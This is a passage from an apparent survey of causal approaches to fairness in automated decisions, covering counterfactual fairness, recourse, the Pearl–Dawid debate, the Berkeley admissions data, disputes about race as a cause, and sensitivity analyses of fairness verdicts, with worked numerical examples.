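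To apply the test, the analyst first decides which factors count as a person's opportunity. The analyst then takes all the alternatives in which the person gets a given decision and checks whether the opportunity factors have the same distribution in those alternatives as they do for everyone else. If opportunity means U, the tax software fails the test, because an immigrant needs a U of at least 0.3 to avoid a flag and a local needs only 0.1.

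The two tests can give different verdicts if the authority corrects the software by lowering the threshold for immigrants to 0.6. Everyone now needs a U of at least 0.1. Changing a person's nationality no longer changes the decision, so the software passes Pearl's test. It also passes the opportunity test if opportunity means U alone. But if the analyst counts income as part of opportunity, the software fails the opportunity test, because the immigrants it clears have lower incomes than the locals it clears. Flagging people at random would fail for the same reason.

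Bynum and colleagues found this pattern in data on US law students. They tested four ways of predicting first-year grades on a sample of 5,000 students, including random guessing and a predictor built to pass the standard counterfactual fairness test. When they counted the law school entrance exam score as part of opportunity, all four failed. They conclude that if the imbalance in scores is itself unjust, no predictor can repair it, and someone would have to change the process that produced the scores. If the imbalance is acceptable, the analyst can leave the scores out of the opportunity set. The analyst still has to make that moral judgment, but the test makes it explicit.

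Recourse, meaning advice on how to reverse a decision, differs because somebody will act on it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* accepts that Pearl's account suits recourse better. If a bank tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more, the advice works only if the bank has accounted for how the extra income would affect her savings and anything else the bank considers.

In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs another 0.5 of income if her spending stays the same. If she spends half of any increase, she needs another 1, and if she spends all of it, no increase is enough.

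Plečko and colleagues also question whether the background should stay fixed in recourse. A student who retakes a failed exam two weeks later, after going to office hours, has the same ability but may have slept better or be under more stress. Earlier causal work on recourse treated a second attempt as a counterfactual version of the first, with an identical background.

The same goes for Ana. Suppose a course would add 0.1 to her income next year, and that U follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If her U stays at 0.2, the course brings her income to exactly 0.8 and the software clears her. If next year's U has a correlation of 0.5 with this year's, her chance of being cleared is about 28%. If it is independent of this year's, the chance is about 16%. An adviser who promised her success based on the first calculation could badly mislead her.

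Data can at least help here. The authority can record the same people before and after they take the course. Plečko and colleagues develop ways to use these paired records to estimate the link between the two backgrounds and to test whether its assumed form fits. Although the pairs are evidence about how people change from one year to the next, they don't show what Ana would have earned this year if she had already taken the course.

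### The dispute over the hidden background

Pearl and Dawid disagree about whether anything real corresponds to U in cases like Maria's. Pearl makes a chancy model deterministic by adding "response variables". Maria's would record which of the four groups she belongs to, and so what she would do with and without a flag. Pearl and Jin Tian said such variables represent details the researchers don't know, including a person's physiology, history and attitudes and the time and manner of the treatment. On this view, probabilities express ignorance of those details. Pearl also defends determinism as a working assumption because he thinks some counterfactual concepts can be defined only within a deterministic framework.

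Dawid objects that this is metaphysics, because no experiment can reveal one person's pair of outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the use of such pairs to choose medical treatments "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause harm. They argue that the pairs make sense only if the present state of the universe fixes its entire future. Even then, it is hard to account for a doctor's free decision or for events after the treatment. Whether or not the universe is deterministic, people have limited information, so their predictions must be probabilistic.

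*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues in response that decisions based on counterfactual outcomes can be coherent, and that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value. This answers the suggestion that caring about such outcomes is irrational, but not Dawid's complaint about evidence. A coherent decision-maker still needs a probability for Maria's outcome without the flag, which the agency's data can't supply.

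Pearl has been ambiguous about what response variables are. He once wrote that a response variable's value could stand for either a person's identity, such as a name, or the person's relevant characteristics. Dawid and the statistician Vanessa Didelez objected that these are very different. A name is only a label and explains nothing about the rent. Relevant characteristics would explain it, but claiming that they always determine the outcome assumes determinism. Beckers agrees with the objection and also argues that suitable characteristics need not exist even in a deterministic world.

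A machine with a three-position dial and a lamp illustrates the argument. The lamp is red at position 1, green at 2 and blue at 3. Suppose no finer description of the dial is possible. A model that records only whether the dial is at position 1 is chancy, because at any other position the lamp may be green or blue. Pearl would remove the chance by adding a hidden variable that determines the colour.

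Beckers requires every variable to stand for a real property and every combination of values to be possible. If the hidden variable were real, position 1 would therefore come in two versions, one for each value of that variable. Position 1 does not have different versions, so the hidden variable cannot be real.

The obvious reply is to include the dial's exact position in the model. Beckers answers that nobody has an independent criterion for choosing the right variables, and that many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into finer ones. A defender of Pearl could also reject the demand that all combinations be possible, since "which of positions 2 and 3 the dial is at, if it isn't at 1" seems real enough. So the argument depends on a strict view of what counts as a variable, but it does show that determinism at the finest level is not enough to justify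 a deterministic model at the level of flags and rent.

Beckers proposes a compromise that accepts Pearl's view that counterfactuals have definite probabilities and Dawid's rejection of unreal variables and universal determinism. Under this compromise, a model must use only realistic variables and include every cause, even those that affect only one variable. The remaining chance is then independent from one alternative to another. Dawid briefly suggested the same independence assumption in 2000 for models that already contain all the relevant characteristics.

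### Whether a model can include every cause

The compromise is useful only if someone can establish that a model is complete. Beckers names computer programs, including AI systems, as an important class of cases where this is possible because people built them. Engineers who have the agency's code and a log of everything the code read can list what determined a flag.

People who evaluate a counterfactual also have to decide how to treat randomness. Suppose the software gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, picks a random number in the same range, and flags the claim if the number is below the score. Maria's claim scored 0.6, but would have scored 0.3 if the software had ignored her postcode. If the random number is treated as a matter of chance in the imagined alternative, there is a 70% chance that the software would not have flagged it.

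But a program's random numbers usually come from a deterministic procedure, and the log may show that Maria's was 0.45. With that number, the software would certainly not have flagged her. Beckers regards such procedures, including those in language models, as details that analysts usually ignore. Ignoring them is sensible when judging the software's general policy, but it would be odd to ignore a logged number when judging a complaint about Maria's own flag.

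For people, completeness is much harder to establish. A complete model of Maria's rent would need roughly the kinds of hidden details that Tian and Pearl list, along with anything that happened after the flag, such as an illness or a lost job. An analyst could add one variable called "all other causes", which Beckers accepts as realistic, but nobody could measure it. Beckers considers it a very strong assumption that a model already contains every relevant variable, and says it needs careful justification.

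Leaving a cause out of a model can change the answer even if the model still matches the agency's totals. Suppose the agency has been underpaying half of its claimants. Of these, 20% fall behind if flagged and 80% if not, because a review corrects their payments. For the other half, the figures are reversed. Overall, 50% fall behind with or without a flag. In a model that leaves out underpayment, Maria has a 50% chance of having kept up without the flag. Including it raises the chance to 68%, even if nobody knows whether she was underpaid, because most flagged people who fall behind were paid correctly. If her file shows that she was paid correctly, the chance is 80%, and if it shows that she was underpaid, 20%.

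## How a fairness verdict changes with the causal model

Including the agency's underpayments in the model changed the chance that Maria would have kept up with her rent. A change like this can turn a pass into a fail in a fairness test.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the best-known test of this kind. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

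P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and X is the rest of the person's record. Ŷ(a) is the prediction the person gets with her actual attribute, a, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would have got with another value, a′. The equation must hold for every record, every prediction y and every alternative a′. Both sides condition on her actual record, so the analyst goes through the same three steps as Bob's auditor.

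A weaker rule would compare only the average predictions that groups would get. Kusner and colleagues reject it because software could discriminate strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half without changing the average. But a test that protects individuals needs a coupling, which can't be learned from the data.

Software can fail the fairness test even if it does not use the protected attribute. In an example from the same paper, an insurer cannot observe aggressive driving, which makes people more likely both to crash and to buy a red car. Drivers of one race also like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer charges extra for red cars, it overcharges drivers of that race without using race. If it uses both colour and race, it can discount the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race and charge only for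 aggression.

A simpler way to pass is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. The verdict then depends on which causal arrows the analyst draws. Suppose an analyst thinks race and car colour are correlated only because both depend on where a driver's family comes from. In that model, race has no effect on colour, so the surcharge on red cars passes. It fails again if the analyst also treats family origin as a protected attribute.

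### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues applied their definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, without penalising anyone for race or sex. They described three levels of assumption.

At level 1, the software uses only observed variables that race and sex don't affect. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, so none of them qualified. Level 2 adds a hidden variable, called knowledge, that influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades but does not depend on race or sex. The software estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that estimate. Level 3 assumes additive noise, meaning that a student's college grades and LSAT score each equal an average for her race and sex plus a personal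 term. The software predicts from the personal terms.

| What the software uses | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| College grades, LSAT score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| College grades and LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Personal terms (level 3) | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |

The researchers checked the two ordinary predictors for fairness by assuming the knowledge model was true. They used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Both predictors gave different results when race changed, although the one that ignored race and sex came closer to passing the check. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had very little influence on college grades and LSAT scores in the fitted model.

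These verdicts assume the knowledge model is right. Under that model, even the level 3 predictor would not strictly pass, because race multiplies a student's expected LSAT score rather than adding to it. Suppose a change of race would lower expected scores by 10%. A student whose knowledge puts her 5 points above her group's average would then be only 4.5 points above the new average, and her predicted grade would fall slightly.

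Kusner and colleagues wrote that assumptions about counterfactuals generally can't be falsified, even by experiments on every variable, and that people should treat models that rely on them as provisional.

### Two explanations of the same loan records

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives two causal models with different arrows that produce exactly the same data. The variables are abstract, but suppose they describe borrowers. Half belong to group +1 and half to group −1. The records show each person's group, savings and credit rating, and whether the person repays debts.

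In the savings model, group affects savings, and only savings affect repayment. A rating agency calculates the credit rating by subtracting the group number from savings.

In the rating model, a person's group affects repayment directly, so 88% of group +1 repay and 12% of group −1 do. Repaying raises a person's credit rating, and a better rating raises savings because it makes credit cheaper. Savings equal the rating plus the group number and do not affect repayment.

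No number of records would distinguish these models. In both, for example, 88% of people with savings of 1 repay, whichever group they belong to. The best score for predicting repayment equals the person's savings in both models.

By Kilbertus's test, the score shows "unresolved discrimination" if group influences it by any route that avoids the variables that someone, perhaps a regulator, has declared acceptable. Suppose savings are acceptable. In the savings model, group influences the score only through savings, so the score passes. In the rating model, the best score is the sum of rating and group, so group influences the score without going through savings, and the score fails.

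The verdict depends on the definition of fairness as well as the arrows in the causal model. Under counterfactual fairness, which makes no exception for savings, the score fails in both models because changing a person's group would change their savings and therefore their score.

An auditor who can read the code could settle part of this. If the software uses only savings, every route from group to score goes through savings, even in the rating model, and the score passes. So the example is a warning mainly for auditors who have only records of inputs and outputs.

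The example also depends on two influences cancelling exactly. In the rating model, group affects repayment directly, yet because of this cancellation, group doesn't help predict repayment among people with equal savings. Many methods for learning causal arrows from data assume that exact cancellation never happens, an assumption called faithfulness. Under that assumption, the records would be enough to distinguish the two models. Kilbertus answers that exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors, since they may deliberately set one influence to offset another. With a limited number of records, an approximate cancellation could be just as hard to detect.

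### What the Berkeley admissions data can show

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes for autumn 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues found that the overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into, and that it disappeared within departments. They concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination.

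In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) treat a fairness verdict as a hypothesis about a family of causal models. The analyst defines the family by choosing which arrows and hidden causes to allow. "Berkeley was fair" then means that the true model belongs to this family and has no arrow from sex to admission. The data refute the claim if no such model fits them. But if one does fit, unfair models in the family may fit too.

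The usual family of models lets sex affect department choice, and lets both affect admission, but has no hidden common causes. In all of its fair models, men and women who apply to the same department get in at the same rate, and the data are consistent with that. Some of its unfair models also produce equal rates. Bhadane and colleagues construct one that works like model B for Maria. In this model, every department admits half of its male and half of its female applicants, but each applicant's result would have been reversed if they had been of the other sex and applied to the same department.

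That model is contrived, but department choice and admission could realistically share a hidden cause. The statistician William Kruskal raised this possibility with Bickel in the 1970s, using an applicant's state of residence as an example. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skills, which could affect both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

Suppose that women avoid a physics department unless they are very well prepared, so 80% of its female applicants are strong and only 40% of its male applicants are. The department admits 70% of strong men but only 45% of strong women, and 20% of all other applicants. It therefore admits 40% of both men and women. These equal rates, which looked fair in the usual family, would hide clear discrimination against strong women.

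Even when hidden causes of this kind are possible, a fair model must satisfy an inequality. For any department, the share of all female applicants who apply there and are admitted, plus the share of all male applicants who apply there and are rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same holds with the sexes swapped. Bhadane and colleagues tested this on the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of rates that were plausible given the records and found no violations. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

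The inequality is hard to violate because it can fail only if the share of men and the share of women who apply to a single department add up to more than 100%, which is unlikely when applicants are spread over several departments. The researchers also give a formula for the range of possible direct effects of sex. If a department attracts 10% of each sex and admits half of them, being female could change the chance of admission there by anything from −90 to +90 percentage points. The range is this wide because nobody knows how the other 90% would have fared had they applied there.

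### Linking a person's two possible scores

The verdict can also change even when all the arrows in the causal model stay the same. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that Kusner and colleagues' test adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler test that requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Anyone can check demographic parity without a causal model. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

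In Silva's example, each person has two potential values of a feature such as an exam score, one for each group she could have belonged to. Both values follow bell curves, and their correlation is r. As with Alice's two doses, we can learn the average and spread of scores in each group from enough data, but not r.

Suppose a college admits anyone whose exam score is more than one standard deviation above their group's average. It admits 16% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Ana gets in because her score is two standard deviations above her group's average. If she had belonged to the other group, her distance from its average, in standard deviations, would have followed a bell curve with an average of 2r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between a person's relative scores in the two groups.

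| Correlation r | Chance that the college would still have admitted Ana |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 16% |
| −1 | 0% |

The admission rule is counterfactually fair only if the correlation r is 1, which additive noise guarantees. But a lower correlation is plausible. For example, if the groups are boys and girls who attend separate schools, a girl who does very well because of one inspiring teacher might have been an ordinary student at the boys' school.

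Silva accepts that demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, but points out that the result depends on those assumptions. If a rule satisfies demographic parity but ignores the coupling, a critic can always pick a causal model that fits the data and under which the rule is unfair. A college that admitted people by flipping a coin would avoid this criticism, but it would make no use of the exam results. Methods such as the one in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) are designed to measure this uncertainty instead of choosing one model.

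### People missing from the data

Law school data cover people who applied to law school, and some of them would not have applied if they had been born a different sex. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that most causal work on fairness overlooks this. The usual models make the background variables independent of sex, which implies that the men in the data, had they been born female, would as a group have looked just like the women in the data.

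A randomised trial would justify that assumption, because chance alone would decide who was in which group. But Fawkes and colleagues give the example of male college students in the 1950s. Most would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

Fawkes and colleagues also consider applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still do well enough to apply are probably exceptional, but the usual model would match a typical applicant with the disability to a typical applicant with no disability.

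Changing the causal model can reverse a fairness verdict. Suppose that ability follows the same bell curve among people with and without a disability, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exam score equals ability, minus 1 for people with the disability. Only people who score above 1 apply, and the school admits applicants who score above 2.

Dana has the disability, and the school rejects her because she scores 1.4. That score ranks her above 64% of the applicants with the disability. An analyst who fits a rank-preserving model to the applicants will match her with someone who scores about 1.6, which ranks above 64% of those without it. The school would reject that score too, so the analyst concludes that it treated Dana fairly. But her ability is 2.4, and the school would have admitted her if she didn't have the disability.

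The analyst's model fits the applicants' records perfectly. It is wrong about Dana because people with the disability need more ability than others to reach the point of applying, and those who fell short are not in the data.

Silva praises the paper but thinks this criticism of counterfactual fairness goes too far. If the disability never raises anyone's score, then among applicants with equal scores, a counterfactually fair predictor can rate those with the disability at least as highly as the others. That is true in Dana's case too, but the model gives her only 0.2 extra points when the disability lowered her score by 1 point.

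Researchers can sometimes detect selection from the data itself. The Adult dataset, which fairness researchers often use, contains US census records of people who reported some working hours and earnings of more than $100. Women are 47.5% as likely as men to be in the dataset, but a woman who meets these conditions is certain to be included. For the usual model to be right, she would have to be about 2.1 times as likely to be included if she had been a man, which is an impossible probability of 210%. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model of the usual kind gives the right counterfactuals for these data.

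The same check doesn't refute the usual model for the law school data, because we don't know of any group of women who are certain to apply. The argument against that model rests instead on the plausible claim that college grades and LSAT scores affect who applies. A census or a random sample of the whole population would avoid the problem, but lenders and colleges mostly have records only of people who came to them.

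### Whether race or sex is a separate switch

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis. A baby's sex is close to random, but in the US a baby's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, and it is unclear which of these should change when we imagine the baby being of a different race.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual counterfactual tests for racial discrimination rest on a mistake about what race is. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. The tests likewise treat race as something that one could apply to otherwise identical people. That makes sense if race is only an outward sign such as skin colour, but most academics say they believe that racial categories are products of slavery, colonisation,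 segregation and other institutions. On that view, race affects what a person's other traits mean to people. For example, a hoodie that is harmless on a person of one race can get a person of another race killed. Changing someone's race would therefore change other things about them too.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies a similar argument to Berkeley admissions. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst must be able to change one of these mechanisms without disturbing the other, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category. If women's tendency to apply to certain departments is one of them, the analyst cannot separate sex from department choice to measure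 its direct effect. They would rather diagram what makes up a category and then debate which treatment of it is wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races don't exist, a person has no race to change. If races are social constructions, changing a person's race makes little sense apart from the injustices that produced those races. The theory that race is a biological trait fits the counterfactual test best, but they regard it as scientifically outdated.

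Kusner and colleagues defend counterfactual tests by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva, who also defends the tests, argues that having many aspects doesn't prevent race from being a cause. This answers the claim that race has no effects, but the analyst still has to decide which aspects to change.

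Another answer is to change only what a decision-maker perceives. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. The names affected how many employers called back. This result is good evidence of discrimination whatever the correct account of race is, and interpreting it doesn't require imagining how an applicant's life would have gone if they had been of another race.

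The two readings can give opposite verdicts on the same software. The law school predictor that uses only college grades and LSAT scores passes if we change only the school's belief about the applicant's race, because her grades and scores stay the same. If we suppose instead that she had been of another race from birth, her grades and scores may change, and the predictor fails, as it did in Kusner and colleagues' simulation. Fawkes and colleagues note that if the change happens at the moment of application, it makes little sense to alter grades she earned before then.

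According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most causal researchers now use the narrower reading, which defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate this effect with the kind of discrimination that US law calls disparate treatment. Studies of it could therefore establish or discredit discrimination claims in court. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed perception of race to change, so this reading still needs a theory of race.

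Weinberger thinks perception explains part of the résumé experiment but cannot replace race throughout a causal model. An employer's perception of an applicant today doesn't explain why she had fewer chances to gain qualifications years ago. He prefers to say that the experiment changes a signal of race. A name matters only because it carries information about race, and whether something counts as such a signal depends partly on social facts and moral judgments. This is compatible with the view that race is a social construction.

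Weinberger limits the proposal to cases where someone detects a person's race. Redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, works through location instead. A lender that rejected every application from a mostly Black neighbourhood would pass a test that changed only the applicants' names.

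## Testing a fairness verdict across several models

An auditor who doubts a causal model can repeat the fairness test under other models and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor can get these models by asking experts to list them, adding hidden causes to an existing model, or using a computer to search for models that fit the data.

### Fairness under every model on a list

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed training software to be fair under several competing causal models at once. The models might differ in their arrows, in how hidden variables enter the rules, or in which effects of a protected attribute count as unfair. Some of these disagreements are moral. For example, a strict meritocrat might want the analyst to hold a student's hours of study fixed when changing the student's race, even if race affects how much time the student has to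 study.

Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict a requirement. In the tax example, suppose one auditor thinks that being an immigrant lowers a person's income by 0.2, and another thinks it lowers it by 0.3. To be fair under both models, the software must give a local who earns 0.7 the same fraud score she would have got as an immigrant. She would then have earned 0.5 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, so immigrants who earn 0.4 and 0.5 must get the same score. The same argument applies at every income, so the score can't fall steadily as income rises. With enough models, the only software that passes under all of them gives everyone the same score.

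Russell and colleagues therefore allow small differences. They call software (ε, δ)-approximately fair if

P(|f(x_a, a) − f(x_a′, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the score, x_a is the person's record in her actual group, and x_a′ is the record she would have had in another group. Given her actual record, the probability that changing her group alters her score by at most ε must be at least 1 − δ. If the model determines her record in the other group exactly, δ can be 0.

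Suppose the tax software adds 0.25 to every immigrant's income and then computes the fraud score as 1 minus income. The local who earns 0.7 scores 0.30. As an immigrant, she would have scored 0.25 under the first auditor's model and 0.35 under the second's, so the software is fair to within 0.05 under both. But if the authority investigates everyone who scores above 0.32, it would have investigated her as an immigrant under the second auditor's model, although it does not investigate her as a local.

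This score is also the average of two others. One adds 0.2 and is exactly fair under the first model, and the other adds 0.3 and is exactly fair under the second. Their average is exactly fair under neither model. Russell and colleagues advise against averaging over models for this reason, and because a regulator may want to limit the worst case.

Their method takes a dataset and a list of causal models, and produces a predictor:

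1. Fit each causal model to the data.
2. Use each model to generate the record that each person would have had in another group.
3. Train the predictor to minimise its errors plus a penalty, which grows with the amount by which changes of group alter the score by more than ε.
4. Try penalties of different strengths and keep the weakest one that makes the predictor fair enough under every model.

The researchers tested this on the law school data, using the additive noise model and the knowledge model from their earlier work. As they lowered ε, the predictor became fairer and less accurate. They ran a second test on records from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had published these records as part of its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Even with strict settings, the classifiers predicted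 reoffending much better than a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone. In both tests, the researchers accepted a predictor once 95% of people met the condition under both models, so one person in twenty could face a larger difference than ε and δ imply.

The method can't ensure fairness under a model that isn't on the list. A third tax auditor, who thinks nationality has no effect on income, would find a difference of 0.25 in the example above. The two COMPAS models differed in whether a defendant's criminal record affects the COMPAS score, but in both, hidden traits called juvenile and adult criminality don't depend on race. Someone who thinks racial inequality makes people more likely to commit crimes would disagree with both models.

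### Adding a measured amount of confounding

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) start from one causal model and add hidden common causes of increasing strength. In their law school model, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. Some of the link between grades and scores could instead come from something unrecorded that helps with both, such as a quiet place to study. Nobody can separate the two explanations using the records, so the auditor sets the strength of the hidden cause by hand.

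The sensitivity parameter is p, the correlation between a student's personal terms for grades and for LSAT scores. If p is 0.5, a student whose grades are one standard deviation better than her race predicts will, on average, have an LSAT score half a standard deviation better than her race and grades predict. The check then has four steps:

1. Fit the model with p set to 0, calculate everyone's personal terms, and train a predictor that uses only those terms.
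2. Fit the model again with p at the chosen value, and use it to generate the grades and scores each student would have had if she were of another race.
3. Calculate the imagined students' personal terms with the first model and run the predictor on them. If the first model were right, no prediction would change.
4. Average the squared changes in the predictions. This is the counterfactual unfairness at that value of p.

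With two variables, the worst case occurs at the largest correlation the auditor allows. With three or more, the worst combination may include smaller correlations, so an optimiser has to search for it.

An auditor can ask experts for the largest plausible correlation and report the unfairness at that value. Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest finding the smallest correlation that makes the unfairness unacceptable, then asking experts whether confounding could be that strong.

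In the law school data, unfairness jumped as p moved away from 0, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. The researchers suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. A second test gave a similar curve. It used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict their health from three measures of satisfaction at work, with race as the protected attribute.

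In both tests, the unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently. They measured how far the ordinary predictions were from the supposedly fair predictor's, instead of changing people's race and recomputing the ordinary predictions.

The check also keeps the arrows and additive noise fixed, and adds confounding only between grades and scores, not between race and either of them. This limits how much it can detect. If all the rules were linear and fitted without a penalty, changing a student's race would shift her grades and score by the average gaps between the groups, whatever the value of p. The measured unfairness would then be zero even at a correlation of 0.9.

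*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden factors to be linked to the protected attribute itself and doesn't assume additive noise. It examines a group's average outcomes and separates three effects. A direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the decision. An indirect effect goes through something the attribute changes, such as a criminal record. A spurious effect is a difference between groups that the attribute doesn't cause, such as one due to birthplace.

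Their sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how much a hidden factor could reveal about a person's group. For an attribute with two values, it means that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of belonging to the group, given z and u) / (odds given z alone) ≤ Γ

where z is what the auditor has measured and u is the hidden factor. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. If it is 2 and half of the people with a certain record are immigrants, learning the hidden factor could move that share to anything between a third and two thirds.

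For example, suppose the tax software flags 40% of immigrants and 30% of locals with similar records, and the two groups are the same size. Suppose also that the software flags exactly the people who have some hidden characteristic, which being an immigrant did not cause. There are then four immigrants for every three locals among the people with this characteristic, compared with equal numbers overall. A Γ of 4/3 is therefore enough to explain away the whole apparent effect of nationality.

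Schröder and colleagues describe two ways to set Γ. If experts can say that no hidden factor is as strongly linked to nationality as some measured one, such as neighbourhood, they may use the strength of the measured link as a limit. If they can't, the auditor can raise Γ until the range of possible effects includes zero and report the value at which that happens. In the tax example, few experts could confidently rule out a hidden factor as weak as Γ = 4/3.

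Given a dataset, a causal graph and Γ, the method splits each effect into parts that can be estimated from the data and parts that hidden factors could distort. It then finds the highest and lowest values that the distortable parts could take. The researchers also trained predictors to keep these worst cases small. In simulated data with strong confounding, the direct effect of the protected attribute was 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.05 to 0.06 for one trained to be fair assuming no confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for one trained on the worst case.

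Using data from a US survey of prison inmates, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar lengths. Nobody knows the true effects, so the similar lengths don't establish that the predictions are fair. The robust model's guarantee also depends on having the right arrows in the causal graph and a large enough Γ. It covers only group averages, so it can't show whether a particular defendant would have received a different prediction.

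A verdict of unfairness can survive this kind of test too. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a ruling that a system was non-compliant under a limit of 0.05 on unfairness. At the strongest level of confounding tested, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.21. The ruling therefore doesn't depend on assuming no confounding, although stronger confounding than the researchers tested could overturn it.

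### Wrong labels and missing people

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applies sensitivity analysis to three flaws in data. A label may be a poor measure of what it stands for, as when an employer judges the quality of its staff by their performance reviews. Some people may be missing from the records. An organisation's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default. Each of the benchmark datasets examined in the paper had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three.

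The auditor draws the flaw in the data as a causal graph and limits its size, such as at most 5% of labels being wrong. A solver then finds the most and least unfairness that the data and the limit allow. One test used software trained to have equal error rates for different groups in the Adult census data. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the worst-case unfairness was the highest value the measure can take.

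Such small flaws can do so much damage because they may all fall on one small group. Suppose that 4% of the people in a dataset are women recorded as having high incomes, and that 5% of the labels can be wrong. All of those women could actually have low incomes. The remaining 1% of wrong labels could belong to women with high incomes whom both the records and the software put in the low group. The software would then be wrong about every high-earning woman.

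Counterfactual fairness doesn't use outcome labels, so wrong labels in the test data can't affect it in this way. People missing from the data also matter less. If the software would treat every recorded person the same had they belonged to another group, and 5% of the population is missing, it would treat at most 5% of the whole population differently. But the auditor needs a causal model to work out how many of the recorded people would be treated differently.

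Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading". The COMPAS data, for example, use reconviction as a proxy for reoffending. Suppose that courts never convict innocent people and that, within each racial group, the police catch reoffenders without regard to anything that affects their risk scores. Those they catch are then a random sample of all reoffenders in their group, so the share whom COMPAS wrongly rated low-risk is the same among those caught as among all reoffenders. This removes the uncertainty about the error rate, however many reoffenders escape. But the police may watch people with long criminal records more closely, and those people also tend to get higher scores. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which later ones drive the result.

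### Bounds over all compatible models

An auditor can also try to cover every causal model that fits the data, without setting a strength of confounding. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Saeyoung Rho, Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), presents an algorithm for datasets in which each variable has a limited number of values:

1. A search method called FCI finds the causal graphs that fit the patterns in the data, including graphs with hidden common causes.
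2. The auditor removes graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as one in which a conviction changes someone's age.
3. For each remaining graph, the algorithm gives every hidden cause a finite number of possible values. If hidden causes connect four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough to reproduce the data and the fairness measure of any model with that graph.
4. The algorithm repeatedly draws probabilities for the hidden values, and rules for the observed variables, that fit the data. It calculates the fairness measure each time.
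5. It pools the results for all the graphs and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

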